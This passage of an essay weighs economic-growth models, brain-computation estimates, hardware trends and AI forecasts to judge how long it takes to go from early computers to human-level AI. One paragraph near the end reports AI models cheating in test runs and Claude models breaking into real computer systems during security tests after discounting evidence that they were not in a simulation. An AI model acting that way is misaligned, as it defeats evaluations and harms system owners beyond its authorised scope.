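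Even the earlier fit now looks less impressive. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a hyperbola only between about 1700 and 2000, which would reach infinity in 2030. Before 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and population took about 2,800 years to nearly triple. Growth then accelerated gently, along a curve that would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

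Korotayev fitted a steeper curve of the same family to estimates of world output between the years 1 and 1973. The curve accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation, but it also implied infinite output on 23 July 2005, so it was useless as a forecast within a few decades.

### More people, more inventors

Von Foerster had a curve and a loose explanation for it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a proper model in 1993, with two premises:

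1. Technology limits how many people the land can feed, so population grows as fast as technology allows.
2. More people means more potential inventors, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

In Korotayev's example, population rises from 10 million to 100 million, so technology must have improved about tenfold to feed everyone. There are now ten times as many inventors, each starting from ten times as much technology, so technology advances a hundred times faster in absolute terms, and the population also adds people a hundred times faster. Because the population is ten times larger, its percentage growth rate is ten times higher, which matches von Foerster's formula.

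The second premise holds because many people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but a million farmers can use the same plough design.

Kremer collected population estimates going back a million years and tested whether the population at the start of each period predicted the growth rate during that period. With data up to 1960, he found that the growth rate rose in proportion to population or slightly faster, depending on the version of the test.

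He also compared five regions that had developed in isolation from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. But there are only five cases, and a region with more people probably also had more land and more species worth domesticating. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, discusses this test in a 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and lists the search for a better explanation as unfinished work.

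Historians also object that Kremer's model treats humanity as a single population. In the year 1000, an invention in the Balkans was no help to anyone in Tasmania or Hawaii. Korotayev replies that most people already lived within one connected region several thousand years ago, and that wheat, barley and cattle had spread from the Middle East to East Asia by the third millennium BCE. The spread of crops and cattle is evidence of contact, but he also infers contact from the hyperbolic growth of population. That inference is circular, because the contact was supposed to justify the hyperbola.

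### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, most of them derived from population figures. His preferred model combines three exponentials and lets each replace the one before either abruptly or gradually:

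| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times faster |

This model's average error was 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. That comparison makes the model look better than it is, because the model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with two for a simple hyperbola.

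To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth about as much as earlier modes had. He counted the jump from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the growth of hunting societies as one of these earlier speedups. The three past jumps imply that the next doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

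The date of the next jump depends on what one assumes the modes have in common:

| Assumption | Judging by hunting and farming | Judging by brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each mode enlarges the whole economy by a similar factor | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Each mode's own output grows by a similar factor while it dominates | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Two of the six dates had already passed when he published them. The other four fall between 122 and 175 years after ENIAC, which would fit the claim of a century or two, but they are based on only three earlier growth modes.

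Hanson tested the method using only data up to 1900. A simpler model, a plain sum of four exponentials, predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold. The simpler model needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which makes industry only about four times faster than the mode before it. Its estimates of the next mode's doubling time range from about three weeks to four years. The finding that every mode is more than a hundred times faster than the last therefore depends on the model that did worse in the test.

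Growth since he wrote also counts against it. World output was then doubling about every 15 years, and in his preferred model the doubling time falls towards 6.3 years. Instead, by Roodman's figures, the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that took bad luck seriously. An epidemic or a change of climate might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and everything that depends on the wheel would come later too. An ordinary curve fit treats such an event as an error in one data point. Roodman lets random shocks feed into all later growth. Informally, his equation is:

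growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ covers wear and loss. If the exponent B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive and the economy is large enough to outgrow its losses, output without shocks would become infinite in a finite time. Von Foerster's formula corresponds to a B of 1.

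For his preferred estimate, Roodman used 36 figures for world output between 10,000 BCE and 2019. He multiplied population estimates by estimates of income per person, mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for the earliest date. He gave ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by nearly half, so the next doubling takes about 68 per cent as long, compared with 80 per cent in the example above.

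Most of the historical output figures fall near the middle of the range the fitted model predicts from the previous figure. In simulations starting from 2019, the median path reaches infinite output in 2047, and the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. The median date isn't very sensitive to errors in the ancient data. Moving all the figures down or up in line with their uncertainty shifts it only to 2050 or 2043.

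Roodman wrote the paper in 2020 and reposted it publicly in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. He calls the result implausible as a forecast. Infinite output is physically impossible because the economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. An explosion by mid-century would also break sharply from recent experience, as American income per person has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820.

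The model also underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates growth since 1960. According to the Open Philanthropy report, the model's median prediction for 2020 was 7 per cent growth, more than double the real rate. The starting growth rate greatly affects when the model reaches infinity. If B is 0.55, that happens in about 27 years when growth starts at 7 per cent, but in about 61 years, or around 2081, when it starts at 3 per cent.

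The model also works much better for total output than for income per person. Roodman fitted it to income per person in France, his stand-in for the richest economies of each era. In the median simulation, which started in 10,000 BCE, income became infinite by 6600 BCE. When he fitted the model to world output since a million years ago, it implied a 98 per cent chance that humanity's economy would never take off.

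He infers from the exercise that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output could rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or it could collapse. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources faster than they recover, and output shoots up, then falls to zero.

### Doubts about the ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not analysed before, and the best-supported ones were, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He concludes that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older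 trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well.

Garfinkel also doubts Kremer's mechanism. When he estimated a key part of the model from more recent data, the model no longer clearly predicted hyperbolic growth. His reading on the history of agriculture also suggested that Kremer overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

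One commenter accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500, which favoured acceleration, may be nearly worthless. But the commenter argues that discarding them leaves us more ignorant and doesn't provide evidence for a single jump. The commenter adds that growth kept accelerating for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that a smooth curve needs fewer assumptions than a series of jumps. Garfinkel could answer that a slow transition between 1500 and 1900 would produce the same pattern.

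He also tests only the narrow claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of about 1. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is well below that but still implies infinite output in a finite time. Nor does a single jump in the past rule out another one. Hanson describes history as a series of jumps, and he predicts far more abrupt change than Roodman does. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that the record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole period since 10,000 BCE, although nearly all the reliable evidence of acceleration comes from the last five hundred years.

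### A century without acceleration

The most recent data are the best, and they show no acceleration in the richest countries. Economists call these countries the frontier, because they can't grow by copying more advanced ones. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Davidson compared figures for the United States, England and France, and saw clear acceleration in series that start in 1700, some in series that start in 1800 and almost none from 1900 on. World output has grown faster partly because poorer countries were catching up.

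Even steady percentage growth may be too generous a description. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. Economists normally assume that it grows by a percentage of its current level. The alternative is that it grows by a fixed amount:

- exponential: next year's level = this year's level × (1 + g)
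- additive: next year's level = this year's level + b

Jones and colleagues find that American productivity has risen every year since 1947 by about 2.5 per cent of its 1947 level. Because the yearly gain stayed the same while the level rose, the growth rate fell from 2.5 per cent at first to 1.25 per cent after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and to 1 per cent after sixty. Economists have puzzled for decades over why productivity growth slowed down. If growth is additive in this way, the falling rate needs no further explanation.

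Productivity takes about 280 years to double ten times if it grows by a constant 2.5 per cent a year, but about 41,000 years if it grows by a constant 0.025 a year.

Jones and colleagues used both models to forecast American productivity ten years ahead, repeatedly, with data from 1890 to 2022. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 per cent chance of being better, but by the end of the period almost all the probability had shifted to the additive model. The additive model was also more accurate in most of 23 countries, where the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly a straight line even during their "miracle" decades. The evidence from China was ambiguous, with a break around 1980 and some acceleration after 2000.

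The step can change, though. In the United States it more than tripled between about 1930 and 1950, which neither model could have predicted. Additive growth can therefore accelerate over several centuries if the step occasionally increases, and this pattern resembles Garfinkel's and Hanson's jumps more than Roodman's smooth curve. Jones and colleagues also say they can rule out only the strong curvature of the exponential model, not mild acceleration.

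Income per person can grow faster than productivity, because people also accumulate machines and buildings. Davidson adds that one-time changes, such as women entering paid work and wider access to education, have raised American growth. Without them, growth at the frontier would look even less like it was speeding up.

### Davidson's case for another acceleration

Davidson set out to learn whether economics gives any reason to dismiss the idea of explosive growth, which he defines as growth of world output by more than 30 per cent a year. He argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady century that followed. Until about 1880, growth fed on itself:

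more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas

Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. The link from output to people broke, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could pay for extra workers again:

more ideas → more output → more AI systems → more ideas

Davidson therefore expects acceleration to resume if such systems arrive, and otherwise thinks that growth will probably slow, because population growth is slowing.

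He responds to the doubts about ancient data by arguing that growth was certainly much slower in the distant past, whatever the exact figures, so any model that allows for acceleration will show it. When he refitted Roodman's model to shorter and shorter stretches of history, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% if the data began in 1300 or earlier, but not if they began in 1600. He concedes that poor data weaken the case for the theory even where they barely change its predictions.

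The recent slowdown is harder to explain away. World output grew more than fivefold between 1970 and 2020 without accelerating. In an earlier lull, from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, it grew only 1.7-fold. The recent one is therefore much shorter in years but much larger in terms of growth, and Davidson accepts that a systematic cause is more likely than chance. He thinks the fall in births is that cause. He also built a variant of Roodman's model that starts from the growth rate the world really has. The effect on the forecast is large:

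| Model | Median year in which growth passes 30% | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's | 2043 | 2034 to 2065 |
| Davidson's variant | 2082 | 2035 to 2870 |

A range of more than eight hundred years is hardly a timetable.

Many people first object that no country has ever sustained growth of even 10 per cent, let alone 30. Davidson points out that the same reasoning would have been wrong twice before. Someone in 5000 BCE, who had never seen growth above 0.03 per cent, would have ruled out 0.3 per cent, and someone in 1750 would have ruled out 3 per cent. The first of these tenfold increases took about 6,000 years and the second more than 150. Davidson's argument is a good answer to anyone who calls explosive growth impossible, but it is weak evidence that such growth will happen, because it rests on only two increases and the figure for 5000 BCE comes from the data that Garfinkel distrusts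 most.

Davidson isn't much troubled by the prediction of infinite output either, since he, like Ord, expects some limit to take effect first. Steady growth is no easier to explain in theory than accelerating growth. As technology advances, researchers get better tools, but new ideas may become harder to find. Growth stays constant only if these two effects cancel exactly, and Davidson sees no reason why they should.

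Davidson takes the absence of early signs of explosive growth more seriously. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether information technology was driving the American economy towards such growth. Five came out negative, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Davidson treats this as evidence against explosive growth before about 2040, though the data ended around 2014. He also grants that a few essential tasks that nobody can automate, or the time physical experiments take, could hold back the whole economy.

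In 2021 he put the overall chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 per cent. Economists in the most thorough survey he could find, which did not ask about AI, were much more conservative. All of them thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100.

### What this means for the two intervals

Davidson's explanation makes economic history much less useful for predicting the first interval. If growth stopped accelerating because output no longer produced more people, there is no reason to expect it to accelerate again until machines can replace people. Human-level AI would then cause the next acceleration, and the old trend can't be used to predict when that AI will arrive. Roodman's date of 2047 has the same problem. His equation contains nothing about intelligence and already gets present growth wrong, so the 102 years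 between ENIAC and 2047 are not good evidence for a gap of about a century.

A short first interval doesn't require an accelerating economy. Since 1945, income per person at the frontier has grown at 2 per cent a year, or about fivefold in total, and American productivity has roughly tripled. In the same 81 years, computers went from ENIAC to systems that some people in the industry call AGI. If Huang and Brockman are right about that, Earth has completed the first interval while growth was steady or even slowing.

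Before 1880, a larger economy could support more people, and growth accelerated. In the second interval, after human-level AI, a larger economy could build more machines that think, so growth might accelerate again. This is a reasonable argument that output could grow very fast once such machines exist, but Davidson says only that the probability of such growth is more than one in three, even if machines can do every job more cheaply than people. The argument is weaker still for superhuman intelligence, because output can grow very fast even if no machine is more intelligent than a person, as in the "cognitive industrialization" that Genewein and colleagues describe.

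National accounts also obscure the technology that matters most here, because they average it with everything else. Hanson pointed out that a new mode of growth should exist on a small scale, growing at its own faster rate, long before it affects total output. His candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, while the world economy took about fifteen years to double.

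## The route through computing

Computer hardware is the basis of the best-known argument about the first interval, which goes like this:

1. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. A brain performs a finite number of operations a second, and anyone can estimate from the trend in computer speed when machines will match it.
3. Software that makes good use of the hardware will follow before long.
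4. Therefore human-level AI will arrive soon after the hardware does.

Few AI researchers dispute the first premise. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that thought depends on quantum states inside brain cells, which an ordinary computer might not be able to imitate. Bostrom thought this implausible and left it out of his calculation. The second premise has held up well, but the third is much weaker.

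### How much computation a brain performs

Hans Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned in three steps:

- The retina checks about a million points for edges and motion, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so it takes a billion instructions a second to match the retina.
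- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it takes about 10^14 instructions a second to match the brain.

Moravec compared this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips matched a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he hadn't measured that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

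Bostrom counted signals instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections (synapses) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. He treated this as close to the maximum, because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same message. He took Moravec's figure as the minimum, which would be enough only if a program could imitate a thousand neurons at a time without simulating each one.

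The most careful estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) considers four methods and gives most weight to one that resembles Bostrom's. He assumed that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, far less often than Bostrom had assumed. At that rate, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses together receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

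Carlsmith also repeated Moravec's retina calculation. Besides detecting edges, the retina anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers and treated them as weak evidence that his main range was too low. His third method sets an upper limit using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts exchange.

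He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 are needed. These figures estimate how much computing would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better engineer could use fewer.

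### Forty-four doublings

ENIAC performed about 5,000 additions a second. The Foresight Institute, an American technology think tank, gives it nearly the same rating, 10^3.7. To get from there to Bostrom's upper figure, computers had to become 2 × 10^13 times faster, which takes about 44 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings | Year reached from 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 66 years | 2011 |
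| 24 months | 88 years | 2033 |
| 10 years | 440 years | 2385 |

The actual date falls between the first two. The Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above 10^17 operations a second when it came online in June 2016, but it sustained only 0.93 × 10^17, according to TOP500 (2018), which ranks the world's fastest computers. The American Summit sustained 1.22 × 10^17 in June 2018. That was 73 years after ENIAC, an average of one doubling every twenty months. ENIAC's additions are not quite the same as the operations in the modern ranking, but even a tenfold error in the comparison would change the expected date by less than six years.

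Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. In 1998 he expected a supercomputer to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed that by October 2005. He expected 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* later narrowed this to "before 2019", and Summit reached it six months before that deadline. Yet Bostrom had also warned that Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two, probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

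The choice of brain estimate makes surprisingly little difference:

| Estimate | Operations a second | Fastest listed computer reaches it | Years after ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2005 | 60 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2008 | 63 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^17 | 2018 | 73 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | about 2044, if the recent trend continues | 99 |

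The first and last estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but their dates are only about forty years apart.

The last date assumes a doubling time of two years, the average since Summit. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts the fastest listed machine at 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second, eighteen times Summit's speed. The list omits a growing share of the world's hardware. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that AI data centres are absorbing the new equipment and that the list has never had so few new entries.

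Hardware might not improve this fast elsewhere, since Moravec's history of computing shows that the rate has varied even on Earth. The amount of calculation that a given sum of money could buy grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, when machines were mechanical, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It therefore doubled every four years in the first period and every two years in the second. Forty-four doublings would take 176 years at the older rate, and they would fit into 300 years if each took less than about seven.

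However, the faster rate was expensive. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a chip factory could cost over $2 billion and that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research. He expected progress to slow if that spending stopped growing. A civilisation with a much smaller economy might understand transistors and still take ten years for each doubling.

### Why the software came later

Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get access to better hardware. His evidence was thirty years of robot vision:

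| Instructions a second | What a robot could do |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | Follow a white line |
| 10^7 | Track a complex grey pattern, as early smart bombs did |
| 10^8 | Follow a road |
| 10^9 | Sense its surroundings roughly in three dimensions |

He also had an explanation for the disappointing decades before 1990. Computers got cheaper, but research budgets fell just as fast, so AI programs went on running at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brain of an insect. Better software could not have made up for so little computing power.

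In an exchange with Moravec, Robin Hanson questioned whether progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If it did, he pointed out, a government could speed up progress enormously by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. The suggestion is absurd because people also have to come up with ideas. Hardware and software improved together in Moravec's table, so it can't show how much each contributed.

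Later events show that hardware was not enough. A computer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, but Bostrom saw no major breakthrough in general AI that year or in 2008. Even if AGI arrived in 2026, as Huang and Brockman believe, it came 21 years after computers reached the lower estimate and eight years after they reached the upper one. If it has not arrived, both gaps are still growing.

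One reason is that creating an AI system takes far more computation than running it. To train a modern system, engineers start with a network of adjustable numbers, give it an example, measure the error in its output and change each number slightly to reduce the error, then repeat this an enormous number of times. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself to learn Go.

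A large training run today takes around 10^26 operations. Summit, the first machine to sustain Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's processing speed, would need 26 years to complete one. A computer fast enough to run a human-level mind may therefore be much too slow to train one.

Moravec thought AI would have to wait until brain-scale hardware cost about $1,000, some time in the 2020s, because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do the work of one person. He was roughly right about the price. By 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 operations a second. But companies didn't wait for cheap hardware, because once they have trained a system they can run as many copies of it as they have chips for. Moravec had noticed this about speech recognition programs, which learned for months and were then supplied to every customer already trained.

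Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. He thought neuroscientists would work out the brain's basic learning rules by about 2012, which he called "a wild guess", and that programmers would copy them. He doubted backpropagation, the method most neural networks already used, which works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. He thought it worked for up to a few thousand artificial neurons and scaled badly beyond that. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 neurons, which won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's language models are still trained with backpropagation.

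This history partly supports the third premise. Researchers had used backpropagation since the 1980s, and it became powerful only when they had enough computation and data. But nobody could have calculated the length of the delay from the speed of computers.

### Algorithms and computing power

Hardware may now be an even poorer guide to what AI can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

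Some of the evidence comes from comparing the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its remaining error as "loss". In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and developers reward success. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the company's combined index of abilities. At OpenAI, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of improvement on a similar index nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

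"Algorithms" here covers training data as well as model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with each year's public training data. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score twelvefold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the size Kaplan discusses, so the proportions may differ in the biggest models.

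Size matters because some ideas are useful only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. With training runs of 10^15 operations, it was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced. At 10^17 it was 28 times as efficient, and extrapolating to the larger runs of 2017 gives about 91 times. A researcher limited to the computers of 1990 might have tested the transformer and seen little reason to pursue it. Some innovations are even harmful at small scales, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026).

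Some of the credit Kaplan gives to algorithms therefore belongs to hardware. He calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments and for generating training data. A civilisation whose computers stopped improving at their 1990 level would probably have missed many of the best algorithms. But one with our hardware could easily have found them decades earlier or later than we did.

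### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would avoid the software problem. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its wiring and simulate the result on a computer. They would need very advanced instruments and a good model of individual neurons, but no theory of intelligence.

Computing power is not the main obstacle. The Blue Brain project, which a Swiss university and IBM launched in 2005, set out to simulate 10,000 neurons of the cortex in great detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole human brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, nine times the speed of LineShine. If speeds keep doubling every two years, a supercomputer will reach that speed around 2033.

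Scanning is much further behind. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000. The number of neurons in the largest complete map thus doubled about every 4.3 years. Mapping a human brain would take another nineteen doublings, which at the same rate would end in about 2108, 163 years after ENIAC. This trend is very rough because it rests on two data points, and a wiring map leaves out much of how each connection behaves and changes with experience. Still, the date is close to the one Chalmers chose for simulating individual neurons well, and he allowed two more centuries for the rest.

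Emulation now looks like the slower route on Earth. It matters more for the general claim, because a civilisation that never discovered machine learning could still reach human-level AI this way. On these figures, that would take a few centuries.

### Two forecasts without a theory of intelligence

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to date AI by the cost of training it. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, concerned "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She took several biological quantities as guides to how much computation the training might need:

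- A human lifetime: a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 in total.
- A brain-sized neural network: extrapolating from the machine learning of 2020, she put its training at roughly 10^30 to 10^36 operations, depending on how long each task takes to give feedback.
- Evolution: all the animal brains in our ancestry together performed about 10^41.

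She assigned a probability to each of these guides, estimated how quickly computation would get cheaper and budgets would grow, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later she revised the date to 2040.

Progress in algorithms has been much faster than Cotra assumed. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, which makes it four to eight times smaller over six years. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year, which makes it about 730 times smaller over the same period. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2026 achieves what would have taken about 7 × 10^28 with the methods of 2020. That is well above the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, but below the bottom of Cotra's range for a brain-sized network. Either today's systems are some way from being transformative, or her middle estimates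 were too high. The abilities of the 2026 models make the second explanation fairly likely, though it is hard to test until someone builds a system that is clearly transformative.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) used even less information. He imagined someone who knows that AI research began in 1956 and has not yet produced AGI, but knows nothing about how good the current systems are. Suppose this person gave the first year of research a 1 in 300 chance of success. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

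1/(300 + n)

The chance falls slowly, because each failure is only a little evidence that the problem is hard. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and adding up the chances for the next sixteen years gives about 4 per cent by 2036. Davidson also measured attempts by research effort and computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so this put more attempts in the near future. His central estimate became 8 per cent by 2036 and about 20 per cent by 2100.

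If AGI has already arrived or arrives in the next few years, an event he gave about a one-in-twelve chance will have happened. That is not unlikely enough to discredit his method, which deliberately ignored the most useful evidence. The method was a reasonable starting point for someone who had never seen an AI system, but by 2026 everyone in the field had seen one.

### The forecasts and the machines of 2026

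Set side by side, the older predictions have a clear pattern:

| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1998 | Brain-scale hardware at low cost in the 2020s | Roughly right |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Supercomputers at 10^17 between 2015 and 2024 | Right |

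The forecasts about hardware came true, but those about intelligence were too early. Vernor Vinge allowed a wider range, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033, but said in 2008 that he put the chance below 50 per cent. Both 2030 and 2033 are still in the future.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. In mathematics, AI has gone a surprisingly long way towards that. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits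 the central algorithm to an internal Claude model that had no human input. A month later both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Very few mathematicians ever solve a problem this important.

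Other abilities lag behind. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the field on mathematics tests when it came out in September, but not on software engineering. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published in November, the evaluation group METR estimated that the best public models succeed only half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, or about three working days. That failure rate would be unacceptable in an employee.

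Models also cheat. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4 per cent of test runs and Grok 4.7 in 51 per cent. Errors of judgement can be more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they were not, whereas a skilled professional would be expected to stop and ask.

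These systems are superhuman in parts of mathematics and unreliable in some ordinary work. By the skilled-human standard, the first interval is probably not over, but it may be close to ending. Two founders of Google DeepMind seem to take this view. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. As a test, he has proposed giving a system only what people knew in 1911 and asking it to derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Shane Legg has an easier standard, "Minimal AGI", which requires the cognitive abilities of a typical person. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that he provisionally puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%.

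If Hassabis is right, the first interval will have lasted 83 or 84 years from ENIAC. He and Legg know the unreleased systems better than outsiders do, but they also co-founded a company that benefits from this expectation. Even if Hassabis's estimate is fifty years too early, the interval would still be under 150 years.

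## The route through biology

A civilisation that never builds a thinking machine could still try to improve brains. It could select embryos for intelligence, repeat the selection over many generations bred in a laboratory, edit genes, or connect brains to computers. Of these methods, companies in 2026 sell only embryo selection as a way to have a cleverer child, and one company projects a gain of about seven IQ points.

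Test designers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115.

### The best of ten embryos

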